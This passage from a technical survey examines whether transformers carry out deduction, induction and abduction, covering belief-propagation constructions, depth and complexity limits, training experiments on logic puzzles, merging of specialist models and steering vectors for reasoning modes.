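
Each logarithm is the log-odds of a probability, so combining the evidence means adding log-odds. The sigmoid function, which is Domingos's temperature function at $T = 1$, turns the sum back into a probability. In the example of the ten bags of beans, the white bag's prior is 0.1, and three white beans are eight times as likely to come from it as from a mixed bag. That evidence alone would make the white bag's probability 8/9. The log-odds of 0.1 and 8/9 are −2.20 and 2.08. They add up to −0.12, which the sigmoid turns into 0.47, the same probability that Bayes' rule gave.

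In the transformer, each node is a token with eight numbers, which include its belief, its own index and a neighbour's index. One attention head finds the first neighbour by matching indices and copies its belief. A second head does the same for the second neighbour. The feed-forward layer combines the two and updates the node's own belief. One layer performs one round, and Coppola checked the proof in Lean. The exact result rests on several assumptions:

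- The feed-forward layer uses the sigmoid function, whereas most language models use ReLU or something similar.
- Each connection in the network joins two statements. Coppola splits larger ones into pairs, which takes extra layers.
- Someone has written out the network in advance, with all its statements and connections.
- The network has no loops, and there are enough rounds for evidence to travel from one end to the other.

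Loops arise easily. The household example's network of fuse, bulb, lamp and radio has none, but adding a power surge that can destroy both the bulb and the radio creates one, which runs from the surge through the bulb, the lamp, the fuse and the radio back to the surge. The same evidence can then reach a node by two routes, and the formula counts it twice. Coppola ran ordinary belief propagation on 500 random networks with one or two loops. It always converged, and its probabilities were off by less than 0.004 on average in each type of network. These networks had only three to six statements, so the results are weak evidence about large ones.

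The proof also assumes that the feed-forward layer takes the log-odds of the beliefs before adding them. The layer that Coppola sets out for a standard transformer passes weighted sums through sigmoids and has no step that computes log-odds. It could not compute them exactly, because a weighted sum of sigmoid outputs is bounded, while log-odds grow without limit as a belief approaches 0 or 1. The proof therefore applies to a transformer with an extra log-odds step. Storing log-odds instead of probabilities would avoid the problem, since the layer would then only have to add.

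Coppola also interprets attention as "and" and the feed-forward layer as "or". In one example, the statement that Jack and Jill date has two neighbours, "Jack likes Jill" with a belief of 0.8 and "Jill likes Jack" with 0.4. The formula gives a probability of 0.73 that they date. If dating required both statements to be true, and the two were independent, the probability could be at most 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The formula combines two pieces of evidence about one statement, as abduction requires, but it doesn't apply a rule with two conditions.

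The paper's boldest claim is that every sigmoid transformer, whatever its weights, performs belief propagation on a network that those weights define. Coppola calls the proof definitional because it constructs the network to match whatever the transformer computes. He argues that the match is still informative, since nobody designed transformers for this purpose. But the claim also holds for a model with random weights, so it cannot be used to distinguish a model that weighs explanations from one that produces noise.

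A second theorem is more useful because it leads to a prediction that can be tested on real models. It states that a sigmoid transformer that gives exact probabilities for every input must have the weights of the construction. Coppola therefore predicts that in models trained to reason over structured knowledge, the query and key matrices of the attention heads should pick out a single dimension, so that they match indices. The value matrices should copy one dimension into another, and the feed-forward weights should add log-odds, counting both neighbours equally.

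Part of this prediction is hard to test as stated, because a trained model can spread an index over many dimensions, which amounts to rotating the residual stream, and then no single dimension would stand out. The matrices would still have rank 1, meaning that each reads one direction and writes one direction, and researchers can measure that. Coppola's training experiment doesn't test the prediction, because the reported comparison is between outputs. A small ReLU transformer learned to match exact probabilities to about three decimal places, but Coppola accepts that a ReLU model may compute them in a different way.

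### How long a chain fits into one pass

Zhang and colleagues' construction uses a layer for every step, but a transformer can follow a simple chain in far fewer layers. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies rules with one condition each, such as "1 leads to 2" and "2 leads to 3". The first layer joins the two ends of each link. In every later layer, each token attends to earlier tokens that share a number with it and adds their pieces of the chain to its own. This doubles the length of the chains at each layer, from one link to two and then to four, just as repeatedly squaring a matrix does.

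With $L$ attention layers, the longest chain that one pass can follow is between $2^{L-1} - 1$ and $(3^{L-1} - 1)/2$ steps, depending on the order of the links in the text. That is 3 or 4 steps for three layers and between 2,047 and 88,573 for twelve. Tian and colleagues assume that information spreads only by this kind of matching and that the activations can hold all of it.

The shortcut does not extend to Horn rules in general. Doubling works if a program has only "and" rules, with one rule for each conclusion, or only rules with a single condition, because deduction then amounts to finding paths through a network. The mixture of "and" and "or" rules kept Sakama and colleagues from postponing every threshold to the end, and it also makes Horn inference P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and a P-complete problem is one in P that every other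 problem in P can be translated into by a simple procedure.

A model that could settle every Horn problem in one pass could also do any polynomial-time computation in one pass. Any such computation can be written as a circuit of logic gates, and the circuit can be translated into Horn rules. An "and" gate becomes the rule "$g$ if $a$ and $b$", and an "or" gate becomes the two rules "$g$ if $a$" and "$g$ if $b$". To handle "not", the translation uses one statement for "$g$ is on" and another for "$g$ is off". Forward chaining on these rules then evaluates the circuit.

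It would be surprising if a transformer could settle every Horn problem in one pass, because a pass has a fixed number of layers, however much each layer does in parallel. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviews proofs that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates, including threshold gates. If TC⁰ does not contain all of P, no such transformer can settle every Horn problem in one pass.

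The limit applies only when problems can grow without bound. A problem with 30 statements and at least one fact never takes more than 29 steps, because every step before the last adds a statement. Zhang and colleagues' construction would therefore solve all of their problems with 31 layers.

A chain of thought removes the limit, because later passes can use each derived statement the model writes down as a fact. In the small example, the model would write $q$ and then $p$. A program with $N$ statements needs at most $N$ such entries, and each pass only has to perform one step of forward chaining. Huang and colleagues cite the more general result that a two-layer transformer writing polynomially many tokens can run any polynomial-size circuit. Writing statements down also makes mistakes permanent, because a false statement becomes a premise for everything after it.

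### Which complexity assumptions still stand

Each of these limits on single passes assumes that two classes of problems differ, which is generally believed but has not been proven. The table lists these assumptions and one about abduction. NC¹ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. A standard example is deciding whether a long series of rearrangements returns five objects to their original order.

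| Assumption | What it would imply | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | One pass cannot track every series of rearrangements. | A conjecture in November 2025; the results below do not settle it |
| TC⁰ ≠ P | One pass cannot settle every Horn problem. | Follows from TC⁰ ≠ NC¹; the results below do not settle it |
| P ≠ NP | A chain of thought of polynomial length cannot solve every abduction problem. | Open |
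| Exponential Time Hypothesis | For some abduction problems, the chain of thought must be exponentially long. | Refuted in October 2026 |

Huang and colleagues call TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ a widely held conjecture. The limit on Horn inference depends only on the weaker assumption that TC⁰ ≠ P. Every problem in NC¹ is also in P, so the conjecture implies this assumption, but the assumption could be true even if the conjecture were false.

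By the end of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, takes exponential time. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed the hypothesis about 25 years before, and hundreds of studies relied on it, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. Its refutation made wide agreement weaker evidence than it had been a year earlier. The depth limits never depended on the hypothesis, since they concern problems that a computer can already solve quickly one step at a time.

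The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis weakens what can be claimed about how long a chain of thought abduction needs. If the hypothesis had held, the hardest cases would have required exponentially long chains. The remaining claim is that no polynomial length is enough, which depends on P ≠ NP. Finding an explanation is NP-complete when some hypotheses are incompatible, and writing polynomially many tokens takes polynomial time, so a model that always found an explanation that way would prove that P = NP. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post of 3 December on the blog Computational Complexity, describes the P versus NP problem as still open and advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

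Other results from the same autumn are related to these questions but do not answer them. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that one of the proofs OpenAI released in October shows that random choices do not help programs with very little memory. The proof does not settle whether such programs can solve everything in P. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that, under this result, circuits that only add and multiply need more than polynomially many operations to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant without the minus signs. A transformer also has softmax and ReLU, and the limit on a single pass comes from the number of layers, not the number of operations.

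In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then rose to 96 per cent after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

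## What models learn when trained on each kind of inference

BERT can carry out forward chaining with hand-set weights, so it has the capacity for the procedure even if it fails to learn it from examples. Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT learns it from puzzles that take up to six steps to solve. They generated two kinds of puzzles, which I will call rule-first and answer-first. For rule-first puzzles, they chose facts and rules at random and then worked out which statements follow. For answer-first puzzles, they decided at random which statements would be true and then chose facts and rules that agree with that decision. Either method could in principle produce any puzzle of the allowed size, and the correct procedure for solving the puzzles is the same for both.

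They generated 560,000 puzzles of each kind, set some aside for testing, and trained one copy of BERT on each kind. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new puzzles.

| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | No steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Answer-first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Answer-first | Answer-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
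| Answer-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |

Each model was nearly perfect on the kind of puzzle it had trained on and sometimes little better than guessing on the other kind. Training on both kinds did not fix this. On six-step puzzles, the resulting model got 95.6 per cent right when tested on the same mixture, but only 55.2 per cent on a third kind, a variant of the answer-first puzzles with more alternative proofs.

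The models had learned statistical cues, the simplest of which is the number of rules. A statement that follows from some rules still follows when someone adds more, so puzzles with many rules tend to have more true statements. Because this pattern comes from logic, careful puzzle design can't simply avoid it. In rule-first puzzles with more than 40 rules, the answer is "true" well over half the time, so a model can guess from the number of rules without applying any of them. Zhang and colleagues rebalanced the data to remove this cue, but others remained, and they argue that removing all of them at once is infeasible.

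Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) found a cruder cue by accident in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*. Their puzzles give five rules such as "if A, then B" and ask whether one letter leads to another. In an early version, every "yes" puzzle contained an unbroken chain of five rules, and every "no" puzzle contained an extra letter that broke the chain. A small transformer learned to answer correctly, but when they looked inside it, they found it was counting how many different letters each puzzle contained.

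### Training on the steps as well as the answer

Vompa and Tammet (2026) returned to Zhang and colleagues' puzzles in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, using a much more elaborate training method. They trained their basic model, which has eight layers and about 2.2 million weights, on rule-first puzzles of up to six steps and tested it on the other kinds. With ordinary training, it got 87.9 per cent of new rule-first puzzles right, but only 56.8 per cent of answer-first ones.

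They then made three changes:

- Paired puzzles. Each puzzle gets a near-copy with the opposite answer and almost the same number of rules and facts. This reduces the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02.
- A full view of the puzzle. Each token can attend to later tokens in the puzzle as well as earlier ones, as in BERT.
- Written steps. The model learns to produce both a direct answer and a written forward-chaining derivation. Neither output can attend to the other, so the derivation can improve the direct answer only through the weights that both outputs share.

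With all three changes, the model's direct answers were right for 98.4 per cent of rule-first and 85.7 per cent of answer-first puzzles. The written steps helped most, adding an average of about 19 percentage points on answer-first puzzles. When used alone, the paired puzzles lowered accuracy to 55.7 per cent even on rule-first puzzles, apparently because the model had lost its shortcuts and could not learn the real procedure from the answers.

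More layers raised the scores further. The table shows results on answer-first puzzles, including some that need more steps than any in the training data.

| Layers | Up to 6 steps, direct answer | 7 to 12 steps, direct answer | 7 to 12 steps, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

The extra layers did not help models trained only on direct answers, without the written steps. They scored 65.6 per cent with 8 layers, 53.9 with 16 and 61.6 with 32.

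This is far better than what BERT learned, but it still isn't exact forward chaining. A model with 128 layers has many times the layers needed for twelve steps, yet it got about one in fifteen of the longer puzzles wrong. Trained models also needed more layers than the hand-set weights, which solve answer-first puzzles of up to six steps with eight. On those puzzles, a trained model needed 48 layers for its direct answers to stay within one point of the chain of thought.

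This may be partly because an ordinary transformer has to learn the same step again in every layer. The hand-set construction uses identical weights in all its reasoning layers, and Vompa and Tammet did the same in a trained model by applying a single layer eight times. With feed-forward layers included, this model scored 95.9 per cent on answer-first puzzles of up to six steps, compared with 89.1 per cent for a model with eight separate layers. Both scored 63.4 per cent on longer puzzles, though eight rounds of forward chaining could not have solved the longest of them.

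The trained models may also mix two methods. Vompa and Tammet measured how many layers an eight-layer model needed before the right answer could be read from its activations. When every rule had one condition, it needed roughly $\log_2 n$ layers for a puzzle of $n$ steps, as with the doubling shortcut for simple chains. When every rule had three conditions, it needed about as many layers as steps, as in forward chaining. However, this measurement doesn't show how the model arrived at the answer.

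The setting was also unusually helpful, because each token carried a label telling the model whether it was a fact, a condition, a conclusion or the question. Training was fragile too. When Vompa and Tammet switched off weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights, for the normalisation layers alone, every version stayed near 50 per cent. Ordinary training on text doesn't seem to produce the same ability. They tested several open models of about 30 billion weights, which were close to guessing on answer-first puzzles of two or more steps when they didn't write out their reasoning. When it did write out its reasoning, Qwen 3 exceeded 90 per cent.

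Maltoni and Ferrara found the same dependence on written steps in an even simpler model. After they corrected their puzzles, a transformer with two layers, one attention head and no feed-forward layers learned to write out the chain of rules before answering. It trained on 3,072 of about 469 billion possible examples and solved nearly all of the 1,024 test puzzles. Only about a fifth of the training runs succeeded within 250 passes through the data, but four-fifths did with a larger model. A six-layer model trained to answer only yes or no memorised 150,000 examples and did no better than guessing on new ones.

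A chain of thought helps a small model only if each written step is easy to find from the previous ones. In another task, the prompt lists the links of a tree with 16 nodes, and the model has to write the path between the root and a given leaf. The path from leaf to root is easy to write one step at a time because each node has only one parent. A two-layer model learned this in two passes through the data and got 99.7 per cent right. To write the path from root to leaf, the model has to find which branch leads to the leaf before it can write the first step. A two-layer model reached only 54 per cent on this version after 50 passes. A six-layer model reached 99.9 per cent because it had enough layers to trace the path back from the leaf before writing anything.

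### Finding a rule from its consequences

Gray (2026) studied induction in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*. The data come from a row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1, which all change at once according to a fixed rule. In the main example, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s. The rule has eight entries, one for each possible pattern of three cells. Gray hid one entry by ignoring the model's errors wherever its pattern occurred.

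Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, which gives 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0, so a method based on similarity would predict 0. Gray proves that nearest-neighbour voting and several other standard methods must get the hidden entry wrong.

But the model predicts four steps in a row, using its own prediction at each step as the input for the next. If it gets the hidden entry wrong, nearby cells come out wrong one step later, and those errors do count in training.

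Two-layer transformers sometimes recovered the hidden entry:

| Rule and training | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 1 of 8 entries hidden, 50 passes through the data | 8 of 80 |
| 1 of 8 entries hidden, 220 passes, only entries that had failed at first | 47 of 60 |
| Wider rule, 8 of 32 entries hidden | 10 of 10 |
| Same wider rule, predictions rounded to 0 or 1 between steps | 1 of 10 |
| Same wider rule, one step at a time | 0 of 10 |

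The wider rule was easier because 24 of its entries were still visible, compared with seven for the narrow one. Rounding hurt for the same reason that Gao and colleagues had to replace the hard threshold with a smooth curve. With only one step, the model did no better than always giving the most common answer.

The title "Rules They've Never Seen" is slightly misleading, because the training data do determine the hidden entry. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that two successive steps are enough to work it out. Takemura and Inoue's digit-reading network learned in a similar way from sums alone. "Rules They've Never Seen" still shows that transformers can do more than predict from similarity to their training examples.

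Gradient descent induced the rule from many thousands of examples, and the trained model only applies it. Inferring a rule from a prompt is a different task, which Gray's second experiment comes closer to testing. The model receives three numbers and the result of combining them with two unknown operations, such as "and" and "or" on binary digits. It must name the operations and apply them to a new number. There are 49 pairs of operations, and Gray left one pair out of training each time. In the four cases Gray analysed in detail, the model solved more of the problems with the missing pair than the comparison methods did. Its accuracy roughly halved when the training answers omitted the intermediate result.

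The models therefore learned a general procedure, or something close to one, when shortcuts failed and training also gave them a signal about the intermediate steps. That signal came from written derivations in the deduction experiments and from later errors in Gray's experiments. Even then, many runs failed, and the best deduction model still made mistakes on longer proofs. None of these models learned from ordinary text, so the experiments show what models can learn, but not whether commercial language models learn the same things.

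### Specialists for deduction, induction and abduction

In 2021, *LIME* turned Peirce's scheme into three training tasks. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond 'Aha!'*, applied the idea to larger models, two versions of the language model Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion weights. They used reinforcement learning to train three specialists from each version, one for each reasoning mode. In this method, the model writes an answer, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They used little data, about 400 problems per mode for the smaller model and 4,000 for the larger.

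The names of the tasks do not match the 1878 scheme very well:

| Name | What the model has to do | What is missing in Peirce's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Find truth values that make a set of formulas true | The case |
| Induction | Fill a gap in a sequence of numbers | The rule, and then one more result |
| Abduction | Decide whether certain goals follow from given facts and rules | The result |

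The "deduction" task is satisfiability, the problem that Nguyen's source translated into abduction. Forward chaining solves the "abduction" task, or at least any version of it that uses only Horn rules. Hu and colleagues named each task after the method they expected a solver to use. They expected it to do the "deduction" task by trying truth values and deducing the consequences, and to do the "abduction" task efficiently by working backwards from the goal. But the scoring program checks only the answer, so a model can earn the reward by any method.

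Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, object that a model could solve the abduction task by checking whether the goals appear in the rules. In their version, the model has to find truth values that would make a goal true, so it does have to infer a case. In their printed example, though, the only rule for the goal B is "if M or L, then B", yet one accepted answer makes both M and L false, which is compatible with B but doesn't explain it.

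### Adding the specialists' weights

Hu and colleagues combined their three specialists into one model by adding their weights:

$$\Theta_{\text{merge}} = \lambda_d \Theta^{(d)} + \lambda_i \Theta^{(i)} + \lambda_a \Theta^{(a)}$$

Here $\Theta^{(d)}$, $\Theta^{(i)}$ and $\Theta^{(a)}$ are the full weights of the deduction, induction and abduction specialists. The coefficients that worked best were $\lambda_d = 1.0$, $\lambda_i = 0.2$ and $\lambda_a = 0.1$. The table gives average scores on seven tests of mathematics, programming and science, none of which resembles the training tasks.

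| Model | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.3 | 44.6 |
| Deduction specialist | 36.7 | 48.1 |
| Induction specialist | 37.0 | 46.9 |
| Abduction specialist | 36.5 | 46.6 |
| Merged model | 37.8 | 48.1 |

Every specialist improved on the original model. The merged model was slightly better than any specialist at the smaller size, but only matched the deduction specialist at the larger size. After the same additional training in mathematics, the merged models still scored higher than the originals, averaging 39.0 compared with 37.8 at the smaller size and 48.8 compared with 47.4 at the larger. The merged models had received more training in total, which may account for some of the difference.

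The coefficients add up to 1.3, and Hu and colleagues don't state whether they rescaled them. Each specialist is the original model $\Theta_0$ plus a change $\Delta$ from its training. Taken literally, the formula therefore enlarges all the original weights by 30 per cent. If we divide the coefficients by 1.3, it becomes

$$\Theta_{\text{merge}} = \Theta_0 + 0.77\,\Delta_d + 0.15\,\Delta_i + 0.08\,\Delta_a$$

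On this reading, the merged model mostly applies the deduction specialist's changes at reduced strength, so it isn't surprising that the two score the same at the larger model size.

This formula adds weights, not the computations that the weights perform. It therefore does not show that a model's reasoning is a sum of deduction, induction and abduction. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by $a$ and then by $b$, with both weights starting at 1. For an input of 1, raising either weight alone to 2 increases the output by 1, but raising both increases it by 3 rather than 2 because the two changes interact.

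The interaction almost disappears when the changes are small. Raising $a$ and $b$ to 1.01 increases the output by 0.0201, which is very nearly 0.01 + 0.01. The same holds for any smooth function $f$ of the weights:

$$f(\Theta_0 + \Delta_d + \Delta_i) \approx f(\Theta_0) + \nabla f \cdot \Delta_d + \nabla f \cdot \Delta_i$$

where $\nabla f$ lists how quickly the output changes with each weight. Hu and colleagues trained on few problems with a very small step size and a penalty for departing from the original model, so their changes were probably small. In that case the effects would add up approximately whatever the specialists had learned. The approximation would work just as well for one specialist in chess and another in French.

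A successful merger therefore shows that the changes don't undo one another's benefits. Showing that each mode is a separate term would require subtracting the deduction change and finding that deduction gets worse while induction and abduction stay the same. It would also help to know whether merging three models specialized in the same mode works equally well. Hu and colleagues report neither test, and they don't compare the merged model with a single model trained on all three tasks.

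They do offer two other arguments that the specialists learned different things. The first is that they solve different problems. If a mathematics problem counts as solved when at least one of the three smaller specialists gets it right, the average is 49.9, compared with 38.8 for the original model. But three specialists get three attempts at each problem, and three copies trained on the same task with different random seeds would also solve more problems between them than one copy.

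The second argument comes from the text the models write. Hu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini count the sentences that express each mode of inference, and all three modes became more common after training. They told o4-mini to count as deduction both sentences that propose a hypothesis, such as "Suppose..., then...", and sentences that check or correct an earlier result. Peirce would have called proposing a hypothesis abduction. The count also measures how often a model uses certain phrases, which could rise without any change in how the model reaches its answers.

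### Does training in one mode help the others?

If the three modes were separate terms, training a model in one should leave the other two roughly unchanged. Cao and colleagues tested this on two models with 8 billion weights each, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Two larger models, Llama 3.3 and another version of Qwen3, generated solutions to about 16,000 problems. Cao and colleagues then trained each smaller model on the solutions for one mode at a time, using four methods that ranged from adjusting all the weights to training only newly added layers.

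The table shows the percentage of problems the Qwen3 student solved after training with the Qwen3 teacher and the method that usually worked best for this student.

| Extra training | Deduction test | Induction test | Abduction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 67.3 | 35.3 |
| Deduction | 92.0 | 73.0 | 34.7 |
| Induction | 89.0 | 77.0 | 11.0 |
| Abduction | 74.7 | 62.0 | 46.0 |

Training on each kind of inference helped most with that kind, but it also affected the others. Induction training raised the deduction score by about 9 points and cut the abduction score by 24. Each test has only 100 problems, so a 5-point difference could be chance, but the 24-point drop is too large to be.

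Cao and colleagues conclude that deduction transfers best and call it a "universal donor". In this example, however, training on deduction improved induction by less than 6 points and did not improve abduction. They also report the same order, with deduction first and abduction last, on five tests in everyday language. These include detective stories, choosing the most likely explanation of an event, and checking claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. The table shows the average over the five tests for the best of the four training methods.

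| Student and teacher | No extra training | Deduction | Induction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, taught by Llama | 55.4 | 58.7 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Llama, taught by Qwen | 55.4 | 54.8 | 56.1 | 59.2 |
| Qwen, taught by Llama | 68.4 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 69.3 |
| Qwen, taught by Qwen | 68.4 | 71.0 | 70.6 | 67.2 |

Training on deduction gives the best result in three of the four rows, usually by a small margin. In the remaining row, abduction is clearly best, and training on deduction leaves the student slightly worse than before. The same abduction-trained Llama model made the largest gain in the paper, 14.6 points on a test of whether a given reason explains the answer to a question.

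Choosing the best of four methods also makes the results look better than they typically were. Across all 16 combinations of student, teacher and method, the average score is 60.0 for deduction, 60.6 for induction and 60.4 for abduction, while the two students averaged 61.9 before any extra training. Only 21 of the 48 models trained in a single mode did better than the student they started from. On these figures, no mode has a clear advantage, and training lowered scores slightly on average.

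Many of the training solutions were also wrong. Cao and colleagues removed very short responses but did not check the rest, and the Llama teacher solved only 33 per cent of the deduction problems and 16 per cent of the abduction problems in their tests. Abduction may look hard to learn or transfer partly because the students were trained on bad examples of it.

Some students nevertheless improved on the everyday tests while getting worse at the mode they had practised. The Qwen student that reached 70.1 after deduction training with the Llama teacher dropped from 79.7 to 72.0 per cent on the deduction problems. After abduction training with the same teacher and method, the student dropped from 35.3 to 13.7 per cent on the abduction problems, but rose from 40.1 to 47.8 per cent on the detective stories, the best score of any student. Better abduction can hardly explain that improvement. The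 student may have learned something more general from the written solutions, such as a habit of working through a problem in order.

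## Reasoning modes as directions in a model's activations

Researchers can study what happens while a model works on a problem by examining its activations. They treat each activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a model handled deduction, induction and abduction differently, its activations might differ along particular directions in that space, and pushing them along one of those directions might change how the model reasons. This approach is more direct than training experiments, which show which problems a model can solve, or merging specialists' weights, which shows that their changes are compatible.

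### Reading and adding a direction

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation $x$ by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for activations with some property and close to 0 for the rest. To tell three modes apart, the probe calculates three totals and picks the largest.

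Researchers have to test a probe on activations it was not trained on. If there are fewer training examples than dimensions, a linear probe can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the groups are random. Success on new examples rules out this kind of overfitting, but the probe may still rely on another property that correlates with the one of interest.

Steering adds a vector $v$ to the activations while the model writes:

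$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The usual choice for $v$ is the difference of means, which is the average activation with the property minus the average without it. Some researchers use a probe's weights instead, and these can point in a different direction. Suppose the first number in each activation is a signal plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights point along (1, −1). The group averages differ only in the first number, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). Steering with the probe's weights would also change the second number, which has nothing to do with the property.

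Steering works well for some habits of reasoning. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied three small models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 to write long chains of thought. The models worked on 500 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each passage they wrote with one of six behaviours, such as backtracking (giving up on an approach and trying another) or expressing uncertainty. For each behaviour they steered, Venhoff and colleagues averaged the activations over its passages and the tokens just before them, then subtracted the overall average. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. This is good evidence that the vector controls backtracking, but it doesn't show that the models backtracked at the right moments.

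"Deduction" was one of the six labels, but Venhoff and colleagues did not try to steer it. They considered the idea ill-defined because deduction is fundamental to every language model. Their label was much broader than Peirce's term. In their annotated example, a model solves a riddle about something that has cities but no houses, forests but no trees, and rivers but no water. The model concludes that a map fits the description, and GPT-4o labelled this step as deduction. Peirce would probably have called it abduction, since the model guesses something that would explain the clues.

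A follow-up, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), uses a sparse autoencoder to find types of reasoning steps without choosing labels in advance. This network rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a larger set, and the paper treats each feature as a possible type of reasoning step. The researchers still choose the size of this set, between 5 and 50 features, and the resulting types may not match Peirce's three.

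### One vector for each mode

Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for Peirce's modes directly, with a separate dataset for each:

- For deduction, JustLogic gives a paragraph of premises and a statement, and the model answers "true", "false" or "uncertain".
- For induction, DEER gives several facts, and the model writes a general rule that fits a template.
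- For abduction, ART gives two observations from an everyday story, and the model picks the better of two explanations.

These tasks fit the 1878 scheme fairly well, although ART tests only choosing an explanation and not inventing one.

The model attempted each problem with a strong prompt, which encourages the relevant kind of reasoning, and a weak prompt, which gives less help. Wang and Lei kept the problems the model solved with the strong prompt but not with the weak one. For each response, they averaged the activations at one middle layer over everything the model wrote, then trained a probe to tell the successes from the failures. They used the probe's weights as the vector for that kind of reasoning.

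The table shows the scores without steering, with the mode's own vector, and with a refined version of that vector. For deduction and abduction, the score is the percentage of correct answers. For induction, it measures how closely the wording of the model's rule matches a reference rule, from 0 to 100. "Greedy" means the software always picked the most probable token, and "sampled" gives the average of five runs in which it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities.

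| Model | Deduction | Induction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, greedy | 48.95 → 55.22 → 56.46 | 26.36 → 27.13 → 27.55 | 32.27 → 39.19 → 40.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sampled | 47.45 → 49.90 → 51.36 | 24.25 → 24.48 → 24.78 | 39.01 → 39.10 → 42.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B, greedy | 56.86 → 57.33 → 59.05 | 24.52 → 26.49 → 27.03 | 54.67 → 55.74 → 58.20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, greedy | 56.12 → 57.63 → 58.43 | 16.68 → 17.24 → 18.52 | 45.09 → 47.19 → 50.50 |

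Steering with a mode's own vector raised every score in the table, as it did for Gemma and GPT-OSS with sampling. Such consistent gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but many are tiny. Gemma's deduction gain, for example, is about 5 of 1,050 test problems. Wang and Lei also left out responses that never reached an answer, so the steered and unsteered scores may cover slightly different problems.

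Llama's gain of 6.9 points in abduction is the largest in the table but one of the least convincing. The task has two options, so guessing would score about 50, but Llama scored only 32.27 without the vector. Something other than poor abduction, such as the way it formatted its answers, probably lowered the score. Sampling without the vector raised the score to 39.01, nearly as high as the vector had raised it under greedy decoding. Adding the vector to sampling raised it by only another 0.09.

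### What the vectors might contain

Wang and Lei compared the three vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Most of the values were close to 0, so they concluded that the model represents the three modes in largely separate directions.

But any three unrelated vectors would probably have low cosines. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, as Domingos's random embeddings were. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama's activations, the cosines between random vectors have a standard deviation of only about 0.016. Real activations are less evenly spread, so unrelated directions in them can be more similar than this, but a low cosine is still the default. A high cosine between two deduction vectors from different datasets would be informative, but Wang and Lei have only one dataset for each mode,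 so they can't make this comparison.

Perpendicular vectors can also have the same effect. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) mention this possibility in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, their study of steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. To test it, they trained two more vectors that had to be perpendicular to the original one, but neither worked as well.

A more serious problem is that every success comes from the strong prompt and every failure from the weak one, so a probe could separate the two groups by detecting the effects of the prompt. For deduction, the strong prompt lists seven forms of argument and asks for a brief explanation before the answer. The weak prompt doesn't ask for an explanation, so the deduction vector may partly represent "explain before answering". For abduction, both prompts ask for an explanation, but the strong one adds that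 the model is an expert and should consider whether each hypothesis explains both observations. Because the difference between the strong and weak prompts varies by mode, the vectors might differ for that reason alone. Comparing successes and failures under the same prompt would avoid this problem.

Wang and Lei also looked for the phrases that each vector made most probable. These were conclusions such as "we can conclude that the statement is true" for the deduction vector, general descriptions for the induction vector, and phrases like "Hypothesis B ... seems more plausible" for the abduction vector. They take these as signs of distinct reasoning processes. But in the abduction task they asked the model which hypothesis "more plausibly explains the observations", and in the deduction task they asked whether a statement is true, so the vectors may reflect the vocabulary of the tasks.

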